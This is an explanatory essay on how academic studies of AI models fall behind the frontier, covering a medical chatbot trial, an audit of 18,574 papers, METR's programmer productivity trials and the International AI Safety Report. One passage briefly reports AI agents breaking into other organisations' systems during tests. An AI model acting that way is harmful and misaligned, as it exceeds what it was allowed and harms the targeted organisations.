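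OpenAI could also miss the 2028 target deliberately. On the day OpenAI declared the intern finished, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* covers both posts). Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In November OpenAI added that its reports on research acceleration don't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Anyone forecasting the March 2028 target therefore has to estimate both whether OpenAI can build the system and whether it will choose to.

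## How far published research runs behind the models

Developers make their forecasts with models that the public has not seen. The models that academic researchers test are often out of date by the time a journal publishes the results. News reports on those results may then turn a finding about a few old models into a claim about AI in general.

### From three chatbots to a headline about AI

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama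 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

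Much of the loss happened in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. A relevant condition still came up in 66% to 73% of all the conversations, but only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Of two participants who described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain, the one who reported the "worst headache ever" got the correct advice to go to hospital, but the one who reported a "terrible" headache got advice to lie down in a dark room.

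The paper names its three models in the abstract but draws conclusions about large language models in general, including "current generations" of them. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), quotes Rebecca Payne, a doctor who worked on the study, as saying that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." Newsmax ran a Reuters story under the headline *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), with the models named further down. The trade journal Becker's Hospital Review also referred to "AI chatbots" in its headline, *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*. In the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the headline of *Naukowcy alarmują* told readers not to ask AI about their health, and the article quoted Bean as saying that interaction with people is a challenge even for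 the best models.

When the study came out on 9 February 2026, none of the three models was among the best, and GPT-4o was 21 months old. If GPT-4o was about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after it, it was some 26 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* uses the study as its main example of research that is out of date on publication. It cites the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who had pointed out which models the participants used, and adds that OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

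This criticism applies more to the headlines that say "AI" than to the finding itself. Given the full scenario, the old models already named a relevant condition almost every time, so a newer model could hardly improve on that. It could help only by getting people to supply the details they leave out and by making fewer misleading suggestions. Newer models may well be better at both, but this study doesn't show whether they are.

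### An audit of 18,574 papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) investigates how common such mismatches are. The September 2026 version draws on 112,303 records that mention language models, dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026, in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that test a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

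The auditors then calculated each paper's frontier gap, which is how far the tested model was behind the best public model at the time of the test:

frontier gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

Most papers don't give a test date. For those, the auditors assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. A paper from January 2024 that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore gets a test date in July 2023. The paper's gap is 12.63 points, because GPT-4, the best public model at that time, scored that much higher. About one in ten of the papers they could score has exactly this gap.

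Among the 12,668 papers with a score, the median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. A quarter of the papers were no more than about 1 point behind, and another quarter were at least 16.7 points behind. A median above zero is unsurprising because researchers can hardly test a model better than the best one available, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence.

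The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% confidence interval: 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in the papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers from 2023 to 2.21 for those from 2024, then rose to 14.01 for those from 2025 and early 2026. In 2024 researchers tested GPT-4 more often than any other model, and it was still close to the frontier. The gap would have widened somewhat since then even if researchers had become no slower, because frontier models have improved faster. A researcher who always tests a model nine months behind the frontier would have been 6 points behind at the pace of progress before April 2024, and about 11 points behind at the pace since.

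The audit has weaknesses. The two human coders who checked the language model's work often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one. Under their own rules, the auditors should then have stopped and revised their method, but they continued and corrected it afterwards with an automatic rule. They also estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two of the main topics, although the papers it missed seem to be no closer to the frontier than the ones it found. When they replaced the ECI with two other measures of capability, the gap was still positive and growing.

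### How much depends on the test date

The auditors could read the full text of about 4,760 papers, and only 18.4% of these state when the tests took place. The results for the rest depend heavily on the assumed delay:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median frontier gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 points | 6.03 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points | 5.12 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points | 4.07 points |
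| 270 days | 7.74 points | 3.07 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 1.83 points |

No assumption is necessary for the 746 papers that state a date and have a scored model. Their median gap is 3.52 points, or about three months of progress.

These papers are not a random sample. About 28% of the medical papers give a test date, compared with 5% of those on coding, and authors who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model. But the low figure could also mean that papers typically take closer to a year than six months to appear. In that case, most researchers tested fairly recent models, which aged while the papers awaited publication.

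For readers, the age of the results at publication matters more than the test date. The first row of the table comes close to measuring this age, because it compares the tested model with the frontier on the day of publication, except for the few papers that state a test date. The median gap is almost 15 points, or about a year of progress. If the tests took place earlier than the auditors assumed, that reflects better on the researchers, but it doesn't make the published results any more current.

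The auditors also assumed that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo when a paper didn't name a version, which affects 1,897 of the scored papers. They could check 189 of these against the full text. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 cases and had no effect in the other 70. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified ChatGPT lowers the overall median from 10.45 to 7.49. Assuming instead that "ChatGPT" always meant the best model OpenAI offered at the time lowers it to 2.21.

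The last assumption is too generous, since 46 of the 75 such papers with tests after GPT-4o came out name an older model in the full text. The estimate of 7.49 is easier to defend than the headline figure because it requires the least guessing about versions, but it still relies on the 180-day delay.

Journal articles had a median gap of 12.63 points, compared with 2.91 for preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Peer review may explain only part of the difference, because journals and preprint servers also attract different fields and authors. The first version of the audit, from May 2026, divided the gap between review delay and other causes. In the September version, Gringras and Salahshoor explain that subtracting a typical publishing delay can't isolate the share due to peer review, so the earlier split is unreliable.

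### Old models, cheaper versions and undisclosed settings

A model can be behind the frontier because it is old or because it is the cheaper version of a current model. A researcher who tested GPT-4o mini in the summer of 2024, for instance, was using a new model but not OpenAI's best. In 4,014 papers, about a third of those with a score, the developer already offered a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one tested.

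The median difference between the two versions was 12.63 points, but this figure mostly reflects one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit compares for 2,588 of the papers. The audit's data puts their release dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would put the pair just outside the limit and reduce the median to 8.54. The median difference is zero on one alternative measure of capability. The audit is therefore better evidence that researchers often use the weaker version than of how much that choice matters.

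Researchers also often don't report the settings they used. Users of reasoning models, for instance, can often turn the reasoning on or off. Of the papers that tested such a model, 2.2% state in the abstract whether reasoning was on, and 21.2% do so in the full text. Of the full texts on models that can use tools, such as web search, only 5.6% state whether the model had access to any.

Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a poor result is due to the model or to the way the researchers used it. For example, better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified.

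Gringras and Salahshoor try to estimate the combined effect of many such choices on the same benchmark. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine successive downgrades, which leaves 9.9%. The result is an illustration at best, because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and each of those also involves a change to an older model.

Readers of an abstract may not learn which model the researchers tested. The auditors estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). This estimate combines DeepSeek's labels with those of two human coders; using only one coder's labels gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract generalised in this way rose by 23% with each year of publication, so if half of one year's abstracts did, about 55% of the next year's would.

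Some of these conclusions are justified. A team that tested ten leading models has good reason to write about language models in general, but the auditors' labels don't distinguish it from a team that generalized without good reason from one cheap model. A stricter count includes only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, fell short on how they used the model or described its settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. In the fields where the auditors expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers met all these conditions.

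The audit found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Critics who dismiss discouraging results because the models were old therefore need to check encouraging results for the same problem.

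### Medicine, where the delay is longest for the best studies

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) looked at the age of the models instead of their capability. They collected 11,628 records for January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They defined evaluation lag as the time between the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract and the paper's publication, and could calculate it for 5,775 records.

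The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026. This lag measures a model's age at publication, not its capability, so it is not directly comparable with the audit's figures. A paper about a weak model released last month has a short lag but may have a large frontier gap.

Some increase in the mean lag was inevitable, because a model gets one quarter older every quarter once its developer stops updating it. The lag therefore rises unless researchers switch to newer models. To judge how much they switched, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what the lag would have been if researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023.

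Suppose half of all papers test a discontinued model and half test one that its developer keeps updating, and both models start with a lag of one quarter. Three years later, the discontinued model has a lag of 13 quarters and the updated one still has a lag of one. If papers are still split evenly between the two, the mean lag rises from 1 quarter to 7. If only 25% of papers still test the discontinued model, the mean lag rises to 4 quarters, so switching to the updated model has prevented half of the increase.

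If medical researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026, instead of the actual 6.08. Comparing the two trends over the whole period, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that switching to newer models prevented 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred (95% interval, 50% to 65%). Researchers are adopting newer models, but not fast enough to stop the lag from growing.

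The lag was longest for some of the most rigorous studies. The median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of language models up to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. With so few trials, each team's choice of model has a large effect on what doctors know.

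Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model explains more of the lag in randomised trials than the time trials take. Of the randomised trials, 62% named only models from discontinued families such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers that named a family still in development, trials and preprints had almost the same lag. If the length of trials were the main cause, they argue, trials of newer models would also lag behind preprints.

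This argument has weaknesses beyond its reliance on 22 trials. The researchers count the lag from the newest release in a model's family before publication. If a team began a trial with the first version of GPT-4 and a later version came out before the team published, the lag is counted from the later version, so a long trial can look up to date. They also classify a family as discontinued if it had no new release after 2023. A team that chose GPT-3.5 early in 2023, when it was new, and published two years later would therefore count as having chosen a discontinued model.

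The researchers themselves say that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. A team that picked the newest model at the design stage would therefore publish results about a model 12 to 24 months old, a range that includes the observed median of 21 months. Choosing a newer model would surely help some teams, but these data don't show that most of the delay was avoidable.

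### A careful trial with an unavoidable delay

A trial in a biology laboratory shows how much delay can remain even when researchers start with recent models. The trial tested whether AI helps people without training do laboratory work that could be misused, for example to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices took part between June and August 2025. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet.

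In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. No public model was better than GPT-5 when the trial finished, but by February the best model was 6 points ahead of GPT-5 on the ECI, so the participants' models were at least 6 points behind when the results came out. This kind of trial takes much longer than a benchmark, which can be rerun overnight, because cells take days to grow and novices need weeks to learn. If the organisers had switched to a better model halfway through, the result would have been hard to interpret.

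The researchers put the date of the models in the title, so even someone who sees only the citation knows the finding is about AI in mid-2025. The trial can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. It is still evidence that a model can do well on biology benchmarks without making beginners much better in a laboratory.

A delay of this length matters more as models go out of use sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them, counting a paper only if it used the model in its research, for example to classify documents. Use of a typical model rises to a peak and then declines. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half.

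On average, with each later year of release, models took 27% less time to reach peak use and had a 23% shorter lifespan, which Trišović defines as the time a model's use stays above half its peak. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long. The data end in 2025, so the most recent models had little time to show a late peak, but the trend remained strong when she required longer observation periods.

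Researchers are therefore moving to new models faster than they used to, but developers have sped up as well, so published results are still falling further behind the frontier. Faster switching also creates problems. A team has to check its methods again each time it changes models, which is hardest for teams with little money, and nobody can repeat a study of a closed model once the company has withdrawn it.

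### Whether older results are wrong

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a gap in capability does not make a finding false. They did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they can't estimate how many conclusions would change. If an old model could do a task, a newer one probably can too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. Findings about how people behave may hold for even longer. The people in the Oxford study who left out important symptoms would probably have done the same with a better chatbot, although it might have asked them more questions.

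A study may have bigger problems than the age of the model it tested. Of the clinical studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 1,704 used exam-style questions and 1,857 used simulated cases, and at least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. Repeating a small exam-based study with the latest model would update its results, but the question it tests may not matter much to patients.

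Researchers can also have good reason to study a model that is behind the frontier. Bean and colleagues chose their models partly to represent widely used ones, and the safety of a chatbot people use is worth knowing even if a better one exists. This reason is strongest when the model is still widely used at publication. By February 2026 OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to a newer model, so the study was a better guide to the advice people had received than to the advice they were getting that month.

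Cost may be another reason. Testing the strongest models on thousands of questions is expensive, and many academic teams have no budget for it. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare each paper with the best model that was reasonably affordable at the time, but they had no record of past prices and did not run the analysis, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain under a fairer comparison. For their own audit, they had planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much. DeepSeek's model was also recent, so a tight budget does not always mean using an old model.

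Slow academic research may also be better than no outside check on AI systems. The law professor Julia Powles told Axios that the only other checks are inside the companies that build them. If academics withheld their results whenever a newer model appeared, the public would have to rely even more on what developers choose to disclose. Powles' argument is a good reason to publish results about older models, but not to present them as results about current AI.

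### Proposed reporting rules

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Three items would be compulsory, and journals would reject without review any paper that omitted one. Authors would have to give the exact model version, state whether their claims concern the frontier, models in common use or only a particular version, and report whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

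The checklist includes the test date, but not among these three items. A separate specification of the same checklist bases rejection on the model version and the test date instead, and the auditors have not yet reconciled the two rules. Their own results strongly support making the date compulsory, since the median gap ranges from under 4 points to almost 15 depending on when they assume the tests took place.

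Bin Tareaf and colleagues also want authors to report the model's version, the date of access, and the settings that control how it generates answers. Existing guidelines for medical trials already require the version, but only half of the randomised trials in the team's data identified it in the title or abstract. Some may have given it elsewhere in the paper, but another guideline will probably achieve little unless journals enforce it.

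Better reporting would tell readers how old a result is, but it wouldn't shorten the delay. To shorten it, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trial teams choose the newest model when they register their plans, or design the trial so that they can replace the model later. Replacing the model would suit a study of how doctors work with AI in general better than one that needs a precise estimate for a single model. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to stronger models, but they have not estimated how much this would help.

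Old findings can be hard to retest quickly. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with language models playing patients. The chatbots did better with these simulated patients than with real people, and the simulated results were only weakly related to the real ones. A team testing whether a newer chatbot gives people safer advice would therefore have to recruit people again.

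## How a 2025 study of programmers stayed in the debate

Even a study that tests current models can go out of date while people keep citing it. METR published a trial of AI programming tools in July 2025, only weeks after it finished collecting data and less than five months after the newer of the two main models came out. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praised the trial for using the best tools available when many studies still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5. More than a year later, researchers were still citing the result in reviews of how AI affects programmers.

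### What METR measured

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

Developers earned $150 an hour working on real tasks of their own choosing, such as fixing faults and adding features. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so every developer worked both with and without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

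The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks of about two hours each, S was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The researchers corrected this figure because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own estimates. Comparing the raw averages gives +34%.

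The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they needed 80 minutes with it, when they needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. Although the developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, they could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

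Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects. The researchers considered this part of the analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

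The study was also too small to measure the effect on any one person. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* on LessWrong, received an individual estimate ranging from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. The participant accepted the raw result but objected to how others might generalise it.

### What METR said the result did not show

Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might often help developers in other settings, particularly on small new projects or in code they did not know. They also thought that better models, or better use of existing ones, could speed up even the developers in the trial. Early experiments suggested that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, though they left out documentation and tests.

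In August, METR (2025) explained how it had tried to prevent misunderstandings. It expected its main chart to reach many people who would never open the paper, so it considered titling the chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup". That finding had stronger evidence and was more likely to hold in other settings. The slowdown was less certain because its confidence interval came close to zero.

METR decided to keep the slowdown in the title because it had measured a real effect, and playing that down would have been misleading if METR's staff were wrong in thinking AI was advancing quickly. It then filled the title and subtitle with context, such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects, because many people had taken its research on time horizons to apply to all tasks rather than only to software tasks that a program can score.

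### The result in news, commentary and reviews

Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR story from October, reported that engineers "who used LLMs" took 19% longer than "peers who did not". It didn't name the tools or say how old they were, and it wrongly described the trial as a comparison between people rather than tasks. Because the story cited the trial as a check on chief executives' claims about AI, including Amodei's forecast, a listener could easily have thought the trial covered the tools these executives were promoting that autumn.

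Bloggers were often more careful. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (1 March 2026) stresses that METR had tested a specific set of tools at a specific moment. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (23 April) quotes METR's caveats and names Cursor, but argues that half an hour of training could not teach people to work well with AI. The trial gives this objection only limited support, because developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those new to it, and the newcomers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

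Academic reviews kept the finding in circulation. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, from June 2026, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced developers were about 19% slower on mature codebases, but doesn't name the tools they used. *Vibe Coding*, from August, gives the trial's date and number of developers, and presents it as the first independent randomised trial in the literature it covers.

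| Date | Source | Description of the tools | Age of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Michigan Public | "LLMs" | 8 months |
| March 2026 | *AI made developers slower then December happened* | a specific tool set at a specific moment | 12 months |
| April 2026 | *Reading the METR Productivity Study* | Cursor | 14 months |
| June 2026 | *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* | "AI", in a 2025 trial | about 16 months |
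| August 2026 | *Vibe Coding* | none; dates the trial to July 2025 | about 18 months |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other main model, was eight months older. By the time of the March post, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about twelve times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These five examples can't show how common each kind of description was, but they show that writers citing the study often give a date without naming the tools.

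Old results that favor AI also continue to be cited. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, an October 2026 study of developers' experiences, cites a trial in which AI made developers 55% faster. That figure comes from a 2023 paper in which developers built a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues consider that task unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the model's training data. The trial used even older tools than the study that found a 19% slowdown, so a reader who objects to the slowdown because of its old tools should object even more to the speedup.

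### The follow-up and its two misreadings

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
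| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference. The change between the two experiments is better supported. If the first two rows were independent estimates for the same kind of developer, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have been the ones AI had slowed least.

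METR called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

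Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Time measurements had also become less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but could not tell by how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and designs in which each developer either always or never uses AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but might deter even more of AI's keenest users.

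Readers misunderstood the new results in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research*, from 4 April, corrects posts that had presented them as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding*, by contrast, reports that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged" and that the effect on new developers was much weaker, which makes sense only if the 18% was a slowdown. METR's wording may have caused the mistake, because it reported "a speedup of -18%", which literally means developers became slower.

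Even METR's summary was less cautious than its full account. In its progress report for February, METR said the data suggested that recent models "cause material acceleration", though it added that the method had become unreliable.

### Which findings still hold

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects experienced developers, and AI probably speeds them up now. METR bases this view on the new data and its conversations with participants. The bias it identified means that the experiment understates AI's benefits.

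The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them has held up better. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for less important tasks that they would otherwise have skipped, as with the minor code at Anthropic.

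Looking back, the same people estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That is very close to what the trial's participants believed at the time, since a 20% saving in time means working 1.25 times as fast. METR measured those participants working at 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the trial doesn't prove its respondents wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt their figures.

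METR also looked at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Nobody has repeated the comparison between perceived and measured speed with 2026 tools, so the size of the error may have changed. It could even have shrunk because the true gains have caught up with people's beliefs. Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, a commentary for investors, goes too far in treating the 2025 trial as a test of the threefold speedup reported in the survey. The trial is evidence against trusting such reports, but it can't show how fast anyone worked with tools that did not yet exist.

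### Why the old number persists

The original result is easy to cite because it comes from a randomised trial with a public method and can be stated in one sentence. It is also surprising, because the developers were wrong about their own work. The follow-up has two estimates, both with wide intervals, and METR warns against relying on either. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the original being "all over the place" but describes coming across the February update only later, by chance.

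The study also has few replacements. METR notes that most relevant experiments other than its own date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, so evidence about recent tools comes mostly from what people report about themselves. The follow-up suggests that this will be hard to fix. As the tools improve, the old comparison becomes less relevant, but fewer people agree to work without them, so a clean new comparison becomes harder to make.

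Much of the newer evidence also relies on data from the companies that sell the tools. METR's July 2026 estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers used the company's own count of merged code. METR published the estimate as the opinion of one researcher, Thomas Kwa, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no second person had. Someone wary of commercial claims has good reason to prefer the older trial of 16 developers.

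Independent estimates of the speedup from recent tools are still rough. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR examined how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that the tool had made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR regards this as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI most for the tasks it does well.

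*Vibe Coding* cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Developers were getting more done, but review times and bugs per developer were growing several times faster than those gains. The data are recent and cover far more people than the trial, but they are observational, so they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

### How an official report deals with the delay

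Governments face the same choice between recent evidence and solid evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. By October its chair and two lead writers had concluded that AI was moving too fast for a yearly report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*), and they introduced shorter interim updates. PR Newswire announced the first, on capabilities and risks, on 15 October (*First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025) and the second, on managing those risks, on 25 November (*Second Key Update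 of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

Even the updates were out of date within months. In October, Bengio and his co-authors put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 25%, up from 5% at the start of the year. By the end of December it was at least 37.2%. A government website can also make such a document look newer than it is. The Australian Department of Industry's page for *First key update* (2025) shows both the original publication date and an "updated" date of 1 June 2026.

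The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026. It states that it draws on evidence published before December 2025, so readers can tell that the evidence was at least two months old on publication and will be at least a year old by December 2026.

Because of the cut-off, the 2026 edition gives seven months as the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Five days before the launch, METR published a revised estimate of little more than four months. The edition's overview of capabilities also cites studies in which developers completed certain tasks 20% to 30% faster with AI. A civil servant who relied on this passage and an NPR listener would have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI helps programmers, and neither would have learned which tools the researchers had tested.

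As of late 2026, AI may be able to do some, but probably not all, of the things on a list that most experts agreed it could not do. One item was solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. OpenAI's results from the autumn cast serious doubt on that item, although mathematicians are still checking the results. Another was carrying out projects of several days independently, and OpenAI's October data suggest that agents still usually fail at three-day tasks without help.

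### When events move faster than studies

In the summer of 2026, people began discussing models that were only weeks old. On 21 July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 twelve days after its public release. While assessing the model's capabilities, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit an earlier preview to trusted partners. It had previously asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their skill at cyberattacks.

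Then, in August, OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra, which put the model in the news before any customer could use it. Over the same summer, AI companies disclosed security incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Journalists could report all this without waiting for a study, because companies and officials had named the models and the danger made the story urgent.

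This kind of news comes out quickly partly because the claim is simpler. A single break-in shows that AI agents can break into a real system, but not how often they would succeed, and outsiders may depend on the developer for the details. Similarly, one programmer finishing a 20-hour task in two hours with AI shows that it can sometimes help a great deal, but measuring the average effect requires comparing many tasks done with and without it. The public could therefore learn within weeks that new models were dangerously good at hacking, while the best-known figure for AI's effect on ordinary programming still came from early 2025.

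## Why users of free chatbots and users of paid agents disagree

People can try AI themselves instead of waiting for a study, but two people who try it in the same week may be using very different products. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, wrote on X in April 2026 that he saw one group laughing at chatbots' silly mistakes and another alarmed by what AI could now do. He thought they were talking past each other.

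Karpathy gave two explanations for the disagreement. First, many people judge AI by an old or free model. They tried free ChatGPT in 2025, or saw a video of its voice feature failing to work out that you have to drive your car to a car wash. Second, recent progress has been greatest in programming, mathematics and research, so even someone who pays $200 a month for the best models may notice little improvement if they mostly want help with searching, writing or personal advice. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy said that the voice feature will "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid agent spends an hour restructuring a whole codebase.

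If the disagreement comes mainly from old models, a sceptic's doubts should fade after a few weeks with a newer one. If it comes from uneven progress across fields, a novelist could use the best model every day and still be puzzled by programmers' excitement.

### Why programming and mathematics improved most

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts, and for a programming task, automatic tests can provide one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a small program and two pass. Training makes the steps in those two attempts more likely, and in the next round perhaps four pass. A computer can repeat this process on thousands of problems without anyone reading the results. No such test exists for a letter of condolence, so a person or another model has to judge it.

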